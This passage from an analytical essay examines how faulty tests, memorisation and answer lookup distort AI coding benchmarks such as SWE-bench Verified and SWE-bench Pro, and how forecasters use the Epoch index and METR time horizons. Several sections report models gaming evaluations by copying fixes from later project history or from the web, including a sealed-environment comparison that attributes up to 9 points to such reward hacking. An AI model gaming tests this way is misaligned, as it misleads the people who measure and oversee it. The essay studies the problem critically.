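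Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen their tests. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% passed the looser tests. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the same model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct, but fewer than 61%. If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, partly because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer check.

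Their results are compatible with OpenAI's ceiling, even though they flagged more tasks. A system that solved all 383 unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones would score about 84%. The close match is partly luck, since the 31% also reflects the limits of the tested models.

Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong patches, which raises scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. At that rate, an entry credited with 375 tasks would lose 75, more than it could gain from fairer tests. Because SWE-bench Verified had a ceiling well below 100% but also gave models credit for wrong patches, a forecaster can't assume that correcting all the faults would raise the score.

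### The successor

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs, the reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. Where an issue was vague, Scale's experts added requirements instead of discarding the task. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro because models were approaching the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

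The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to switch. Its author had used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found that the most common fault was lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In another task, a correct solution fails because the tests come from a version of the program Flipt in which the operator "is not one of" did the same as "is one of".

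OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three stages:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and look through the repository to see whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then made the final decision and classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
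3. In a parallel review of the same 286 tasks, five software engineers judged each one. This review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation after five months. The faults it named were overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

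Nobody outside OpenAI can check these verdicts because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit. Forecasters therefore cannot recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone, which would be the most useful application of the result. The July audit may also have missed faults, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the 731 tasks for overly strict tests alone, although their false-alarm rate on SWE-bench Pro is unknown.

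Scores can exceed 70% even when 30% of tasks are faulty, partly because weak tests don't stop a correct solution from passing. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Not counting those tasks as faulty lowers their fault rate from 34.1% to 24.7%, which implies a ceiling of about 75%. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives 77%.

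The start-up Datacurve used a different method and got a result very close to the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide whether the patches worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, so a perfect solver would score about 76%. The sample was small, and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

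The best reported score was therefore a few points above all three estimates. Some models may have guessed the missing details, and some had copied solutions from the project's history. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because of such copying and replaced it with DeepSWE.

### What happened when Scale repaired the tasks

Scale AI responded with a revised benchmark in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original set, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because the main change in 228 of the repaired tasks was to the grading software or to information about the environment. Some of these changes only made the tests run more reliably.

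Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When a hidden test required something that the instructions omitted, they added it to the instructions and didn't change the test. If the test was faulty, they generally discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. The engineers also rejected the audits' findings on 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round, which is a reason for caution about audits that rely on AI alone. But most of those false alarms were about instructions that supposedly gave away the solution rather than about unfair tests.

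The repairs provide the best available evidence on whether the remaining tasks were hard or broken. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but models answered "Sample.app" because the instructions didn't tell them to remove the ending. Every model run failed before the repair. After Scale added that requirement, all five systems it tested solved the task. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. For 18 of them, every configuration they had tried on the old version had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

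On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The new version was saturated at the top as soon as it came out, partly because models had improved since July and partly because some tasks had been discarded. But if the old benchmark had contained many fair tasks that were too hard for the best models, those models would have failed them on the new one. Weaker systems score as low as 87.2% overall and 52.9% on a subset of 51 hard tasks, so the benchmark is still useful for comparing them.

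Faults on this scale are avoidable. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied the same AI-based quality check to several benchmarks and kept 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, but 110 of DeepSWE's 113. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing AI.

### Where to put the target

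With a ceiling c, the logit becomes ln(s/(c − s)). The table shows how much progress an AI needs to gain five points from different starting scores, under three possible ceilings for SWE-bench Verified: one assuming no faulty tasks, one based on the upper end of Epoch's estimate, and one implied by OpenAI's audit.

| Rise in score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
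| 60% to 65% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 70% to 75% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 75% to 80% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 80% to 85% | 0.35 | 0.75 | impossible |

Going from 40% to 45% takes 25 more solved tasks, as does going from 80% to 85%. If models gain 0.16 logits a month, about the pace of the plain S-curve fitted earlier, the first step takes between 1.3 and 1.5 months, so the ceiling hardly matters there. The second step takes about two months without faulty tasks and nearly five with a ceiling of 90%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, models never reach 85%. Whether and when they reach that target therefore depends more on the quality of the benchmark than on the ability of the models.

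A plausible correction for faulty tasks can make AI 2027's forecast look nearly right instead of twice too fast. A rise from the best one-attempt score of 62.3% to the forecast 85% is 1.23 logits of progress if the ceiling is 100%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same amount of progress would lead to a score of only 76%, and the actual score was 74.5%. By this measure, AI made 84% of the forecast progress, compared with 62% if the ceiling is 90% and 46% if there are no faulty tasks. The 84% is probably too high, because models can solve some of the faulty tasks. It also depends on the starting score. From the AI Futures Project's own start of 72%, AI made only 35% of the forecast progress even with the lowest ceiling.

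A target is best set at around half the ceiling, where the score responds most to progress. With a ceiling of 83.6%, one logit of progress raises a score from 42% to 61%, but from 80% to only 82%. That two-point rise is about the size of the standard error, so a forecaster could easily miss a large improvement or mistake noise for one.

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified had already passed this point in the autumn of 2024, months before AI 2027 came out. The scenario's OSWorld target of 65%, from a start of 38%, was better placed, though the change of version spoiled it as a check. A forecaster who has to use a benchmark with high scores can at least state the assumed ceiling in the checkpoint, with a rule for adjusting the target if an audit later finds a different ceiling.

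The disadvantage of the middle range is that models pass through it quickly. At the average pace of the benchmark's first eight months, scores on SWE-bench Pro would have risen from 30% to 60% in less than four months. A checkpoint a year ahead therefore needs a benchmark on which AI still fails almost every task, as it did on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025.

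## Contamination and training towards the test

Most faulty tasks hold scores down. Scores can also rise without an equal rise in ability, in four main ways:

- The model saw the solution in training. SWE-bench's issues and fixes have been public on GitHub for years, and AI companies train on code from GitHub. Contamination means this kind of exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions.
- The model knows what happened later in the project. Each task restores the code to its state before a fix, but a model that has read newer documentation may know which functions the developers went on to add.
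- The answer is still within reach during the test. An agent may find the fix on the web or in a later part of the project's history that nobody removed.
- The developer tuned the system to the benchmark, for instance by choosing prompts, tools or training tasks that raise this particular score.

No single remedy solves all of these problems. Newer tasks prevent a model from relying on memory, but a model with web access can still look up the fix for a month-old issue. Sealing the test environment prevents copying but has no effect on what the model remembers, and neither remedy helps against tuning.

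### What OpenAI's tests revealed

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model could have learned this from the release notes without seeing the fix.

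In the study it published in February 2026, alongside its audit of faulty tests, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, human fix and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the other model's answer, depending on what had worked so far.
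3. After each turn, a judge model rated the contamination from "none" to "strong", based on how much new information about the task had come out.
4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and returned the fix with the exact line numbers. The fix changed the pattern that Django uses to check usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had changed. It also quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed and the comment above them. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about Django's login code and produced the right file, function and condition.

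These examples prove exposure but do not show that it helped the models. The lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted were in the old code, which an agent can read during the task anyway. GPT-5.2 put its new check too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another name. An agent that copied this fix from memory could have locked out users on sites that pass an email address instead of a username.

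OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong contamination or estimate how many points contamination added. If outside knowledge explains how GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. The true figure could be lower if some of those solutions were good guesses, or higher if memory also helped on fair tasks.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to it in training. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. The decision was reasonable, since a score with an error of unknown size is a poor measure of progress. The claim about gains is less well supported, because OpenAI published no comparison of exposure across successive models. Anthropic kept reporting the score, though Ganhotra points out that it admitted in a footnote to its Claude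 Opus 4.7 announcement that some problems showed signs of memorisation.

### How much memory is worth

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On popular projects outside the benchmark, the best accuracy was 53%. Some issues mention the file. On those that do not, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 63% on other SWE-bench tasks, 50% on mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 47% on other projects.

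The drop from 63% to 50% is the most informative, because the projects are the same and OpenAI had not selected either set for clear descriptions. It suggests that o3 knew something about the particular issues. But knowing the file may add few points to the benchmark score, since an agent that can search the code would often find it anyway.

Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before the changed code and asked the models to continue the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced part of the human fix word for word on 12.3% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 31.6%. The increase could reflect more memorisation, or better models could be better at predicting a short piece of code. Liang and colleagues did not run the same test on fresh tasks, which would help distinguish these explanations.

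Models rarely copy the whole human fix in their final answers. The SWE-bench team (2025) compared leaderboard entries with the human fixes, excluding one entry with an apparent upload error. The average entry matched the human fix exactly on 6.7% of tasks, and no entry did so on more than 13%. Word-for-word copying therefore cannot explain scores of 70% or 80%, although a model could remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

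Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement in points in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects without changing what the code does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. They also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the bug. The agent worked on the disguised project, and software translated its patch back so that the normal tests could grade it.

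The disguise lowered all four models' scores, and most of the loss came from the new names. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell the least, from 72.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell the most, by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure.

The disguise might just have made the tasks harder, so they also tried it on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, it had lost about a quarter of its solved tasks when they were disguised, and a similar loss here would have been four or five tasks. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but it comes from one model and a small set of tasks. The models also scored far below their best. Vals AI, which tests AI models, measured 73.0% for GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified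 with the same scaffold.

Exposure was much more common than these losses suggest. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and found signs of specific memory on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. Some of this memory may not have affected the scores, because a model can remember a task it would have solved anyway.

Some of the lost points also reflected useful knowledge, since a developer who works on Django benefits from an AI that knows Django well. But the disguised score is a better guide to how well an AI works on private code, which the Automated Coder milestone is about.

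### Old tasks and fresh tasks

Another test for memorization uses issues that appeared after the developer trained the model. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduces one such benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes another, which collects new issues automatically and marks every result that includes issues older than the model's release. Its team tests every model with the same simple scaffold.

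Models score much lower on these tasks. For the three newest models from Google and Anthropic in the table, the fresh scores come from the SWE-rebench website and from reports by AI-Radar and AI Productivity, and the older benchmark's scores come from Vals AI. The scaffolds in those rows may differ.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Gap (points) | Gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
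| Best agent on SWE-bench-Live, 2025 | 43.2% | 19.3% | 24 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.6% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 56.5% | 20 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 tasks | 78.2% | 51.7% | 27 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 edition | 78.2% | 65.3% | 13 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Chen and colleagues) | 46.8% | 17.3% | 30 | 1.44 |

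It would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to contamination, because the two benchmarks also screen their tasks differently. OpenAI screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, while *SWE-rebench* reports that its automatic process lets through some tasks that nobody could solve from the description. Screening alone can produce a gap about as large as the table's average of 1.0 logits. In 2024, GPT-4o's scores on the original SWE-bench and the Verified set were 0.96 logits apart. Memorization should have helped on both sets, since both were old.

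Comparisons within the fresh tasks avoid some of this problem. On SWE-bench-Live, the best agent solved 23.0% of the issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of the issues from other projects, even though those were generally simpler. This suggests that familiarity with a project raises the score by at least four percentage points.

The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.6 points lower on newer issues from March and April. This also suggests that contamination or training towards the test may have raised the benchmark score. The 0.6-point drop is well within the variation between runs, so the March version could still be slightly better than its predecessor.

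Scores on fresh tasks are hard to use to track progress because the tasks keep changing. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13.6 points between two consecutive editions of SWE-rebench, although the model had not changed. The January edition had only 48 tasks, so its score had a standard error of seven points, and the next edition also removed a limit on the number of steps.

Fresh tasks also don't show whether a developer has tuned its system to this kind of test. *SWE-rebench* provides over 21,000 similar tasks for training and evaluating agents, and a model trained on them should improve on both old and new issues. Part of that improvement is real skill at fixing bugs, but that skill may not carry over to other programming work. *SWE-rebench* also notes that developers often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. Tests with a different format are a better check, such as the maintainers' reviews that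 METR organised or the original tasks that experts wrote for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026).

### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but models have since scored far above it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. By September, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had saturated.

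Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it solved 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI's audit did not find faulty, it must also have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Epoch AI's estimate implies a higher ceiling of 90–95%, but the best scores exceed that too.

Part of the answer is that the ceiling was too low, because some of the faulty tasks were solvable. If the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 faulty ones, the ceiling for a model with its knowledge was already 89.8%.

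Good guesses may also have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that some models might guess the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. Better programmers, human or AI, more often choose the name a project's developers would choose. But correctly guessing roughly 67 of 82 hidden requirements would be remarkable, especially in the tasks whose tests check for entirely separate features.

Memorisation probably explains some of the rest. To check, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the fix. Anthropic then removed suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores. At its main setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Most of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified therefore remained.

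Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, but its results are consistent with some memorisation. Mythos Preview did about as well on the suspicious tasks as on the rest, while the older models did worse on them. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder ones. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human one. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it was checking its own model, although it reports similar gains on private benchmarks.

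The same test can't show how Mythos Preview exceeded the ceiling. The share of tasks that Anthropic removed is close to the 16.4% that OpenAI judged faulty, so the two groups may largely overlap. Chen and colleagues' disguise would be a better test, because a model can't rely on remembered function names in a renamed project but can still make sensible guesses. They did not try it on any model that scores above 90%.

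The models may also have looked up some answers. Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated but does not say whether it blocked the web or removed later project history.

The high scores are still informative. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so it can probably solve nearly all the fair tasks in SWE-bench Verified too. A forecaster can take a score of 97% as evidence that a model has mastered this kind of task, but a rise from 84% to 97% is not reliable evidence of an equally large gain in ability.

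### Constant and growing inflation

For tracking progress, the size of the inflation matters less than whether it changes. Suppose that a model's score without any unfair help would rise from 50% to 65% in a year. The table adds either a constant eight points of inflation, or inflation that grows from two points to 11:

| Month | Clean score | With constant inflation | With growing inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
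| 0 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 4 | 55% | 63% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 12 | 65% | 73% | 76% |

With constant inflation, the score still rises by 15 points. A forecaster who measures progress from the inflated starting score gets the pace right, but the score reaches any fixed target early. With growing inflation, the score rises by 24 points and progress looks 1.6 times as fast as it is. If the forecaster extends each line to 85%, the clean score gets there 16 months after the table ends, while the score with growing inflation gets there after four and a half months. The two inflated scores are identical in month 8, so a forecaster can't tell from a single result which kind of inflation is present.

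Some inflation is likely to be fairly constant from model to model. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the issue or its discussion on GitHub contained the solution. When the solution is in the issue itself, every model can read it.

Looking up answers can produce either pattern, as Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, shows. Jain works on the coding tool Cursor, whose developers ran models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in nine programming languages. They tested each model in the normal environment and again in a sealed one, where they had removed later project history and restricted internet access:

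| Model, at its highest tested setting | Normal | Sealed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

The difference hardly changed between the two GPT models, so their normal scores give the right trend. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the normal score rose by 14.8 points but the sealed score rose by only 6.0, so about three fifths of the apparent gain disappeared when the models could not look up the fixes. Restricting the internet may also have blocked some legitimate help, and Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score also dropped, by 7.5 points. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their test environments.

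No comparable measurement exists for the months that AI 2027's checkpoint covered. The fresh-task table shows no clear widening of the gap between 2025 and early 2026, but it is too noisy to rule one out. Liang and colleagues' results are more worrying, because they show word-for-word recall rising from 12.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the starting score of 62.3%, and Claude Opus 4 was the predecessor of the model that scored 74.5% in August 2025. If better recall supplied three of the 12.2 points gained between those scores, the remaining gain was 41% of the forecast gain, compared with 54% before the adjustment. Correcting only for faulty tasks, which raised the figure to as much as 84%, therefore makes the forecast look more accurate than it should.

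## Combining several measures

Broken tests, memorised fixes and tuning distort each benchmark in a different way. A forecaster can reduce the effect of these errors by pooling many benchmarks, or measure something else, such as the length of tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up programmers, or what customers pay for it. The forecaster still has to decide which value of the new measure corresponds to the milestone.

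### One number from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the number that Cotra extrapolated for 2026. They give every model m a capability C, and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Forecasters use the same S-curve to extrapolate scores, with time in place of capability.

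On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.2, the equation predicts scores of 15% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. For a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.9, it predicts 1% and 27%. The gap between the models is 71 points on the first benchmark and 26 on the second, although their capabilities have not changed.

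In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores and has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had software adjust these estimates until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

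The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, and a fault in one benchmark affects it less. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, probably because Anthropic optimises more for code. Ho and colleagues also tested how well different scores predict a model's time horizon. Their combined measure explained 85% of the variation, while SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. The comparison covers few models, but it suggests that a missed forecast on SWE-bench Verified alone is weak evidence about the general pace of AI.

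A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one model can be better at coding and another at understanding images. Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, since splitting one in two would roughly double its weight. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

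Ho and colleagues hoped the index could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. In the real data, they found that the best models' capability had grown by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that.

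### Measuring tasks in human time

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses a unit that people already understand. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

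1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times. A program grades the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-curve that predicts the agent's chance of success p from the task's length t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t).
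4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 50%, which is where log₂(t) = a/b.

Suppose b is 0.6 and the 50% time horizon is two hours. The model has a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 24 minutes.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

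METR (2026) reported in its January update that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Growth had already sped up by then, to about tenfold a year from threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

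Models are weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### A growing margin of error

The measurements became less precise as models improved, because the best models nearly saturated METR's older set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. By November, it had added longer tasks to measure this range.

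Choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on those of older models. The times humans take on the tasks are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, for example because too few people had succeeded.

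ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor leaves the pace of growth unchanged, as does constant inflation of a benchmark score. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that better programmers had attempted the harder tasks, which would change the pace.

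Forecasters can therefore trust the trend more than the latest value. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace shifts the date when AI reaches any given time horizon by about four months.

### Do the scales show how much better a model is?

In August 2026, Lewis argued in *General capability* that these scales put models in roughly the right order but do not show how much better one is than another. Exams have the same limitation. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

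ECI assumes that benchmark scores rise with capability along an S-curve, and the distances between models depend on that curve's shape. In Lewis's example, two models score 88% and 27% on the same benchmark. With a slope of 1, they are two units above and one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, the point where a model would score 50%, so the first model is twice as far from that point as the second. If scores rose in a straight line instead, it would be only 1.65 times as far. Lewis notes that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits Epoch's data about as well as the S-curve. He considers this a minor problem because changing the curve would hardly alter the broad trend.

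Time horizons lead to stranger conclusions if people treat them as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, a single update added more ability than all AI research before it. On a logarithmic scale, the update was an unremarkable 1.3 doublings. Lewis thinks this scale is closer to what people mean by ability, since the time a person needs for a task tends to grow exponentially with its difficulty.

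His objection about the choice of benchmarks is more serious for forecasters. People design benchmarks to separate the current best models, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose that AI's reasoning improves by a constant 2 units a year and its other skills by a constant 0.5. An index that weights them equally rises by 1.25 units a year. If researchers then publish mostly reasoning tests, so that reasoning makes up 80% of the index, it rises by 1.7 units a year, which is 36% faster, even though neither reasoning nor the other skills are improving any faster than before.

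Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. That year, companies began to release reasoning models, and researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. These had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so they were more sensitive to small differences between models. Around the same time, the best models had mastered METR's shortest tasks, which take a single step, and further progress had to come from longer ones. ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but if they share this distortion, one does not confirm the other. Lewis admits his evidence is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

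### What the objection leaves standing

The best reply is that a timeline needs a measure that grows predictably and a value that corresponds to the milestone, not a scale of true ability. The time horizon suits this purpose well because its unit, human working time, comes from outside the tests. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR does not use release dates to calculate the models' time horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth over time. They do not dispute that such growth has occurred.

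Even if Lewis is right about 2024, forecasters should probably still extrapolate the recent pace. The Automated Coder milestone consists of long tasks, so progress on long tasks is what matters here. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. It doubled every 4.2 months on average, all after the supposed distortion, although METR changed its tasks in between. A false acceleration in 2024 would mainly mislead people who infer from it that growth will keep accelerating.

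Nguyen and Fithian's own results partly support Lewis, however. They found that tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes in 2023, so models moved through this easy range while growth seemed to speed up. If there is another such range among tasks that take weeks, or an unusually hard one, extrapolating the current trend will not predict it.

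The reply also does not explain the milestone's value. Lewis argues that when forecasters choose a threshold to extrapolate a measure to, they assume an answer to the hardest question, which is whether the measure reflects what they care about.

### Three ways to date Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the growth of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. The model's date for Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute such an AI requires. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates this amount in three ways, using the time horizon, revenue and coding uplift. Each estimate extends one measure's past relationship with effective compute until the measure reaches the value the forecasters expect for Automated Coder.

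The time horizon is the easiest of the three to measure, but its threshold is the least certain. According to Lewis, the project has considered thresholds from about three to 125 years for the 80% time horizon. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would take 19 months to cross that range. The forecasters also disagree about whether growth will speed up as AI approaches the milestone, which can change the date even more.

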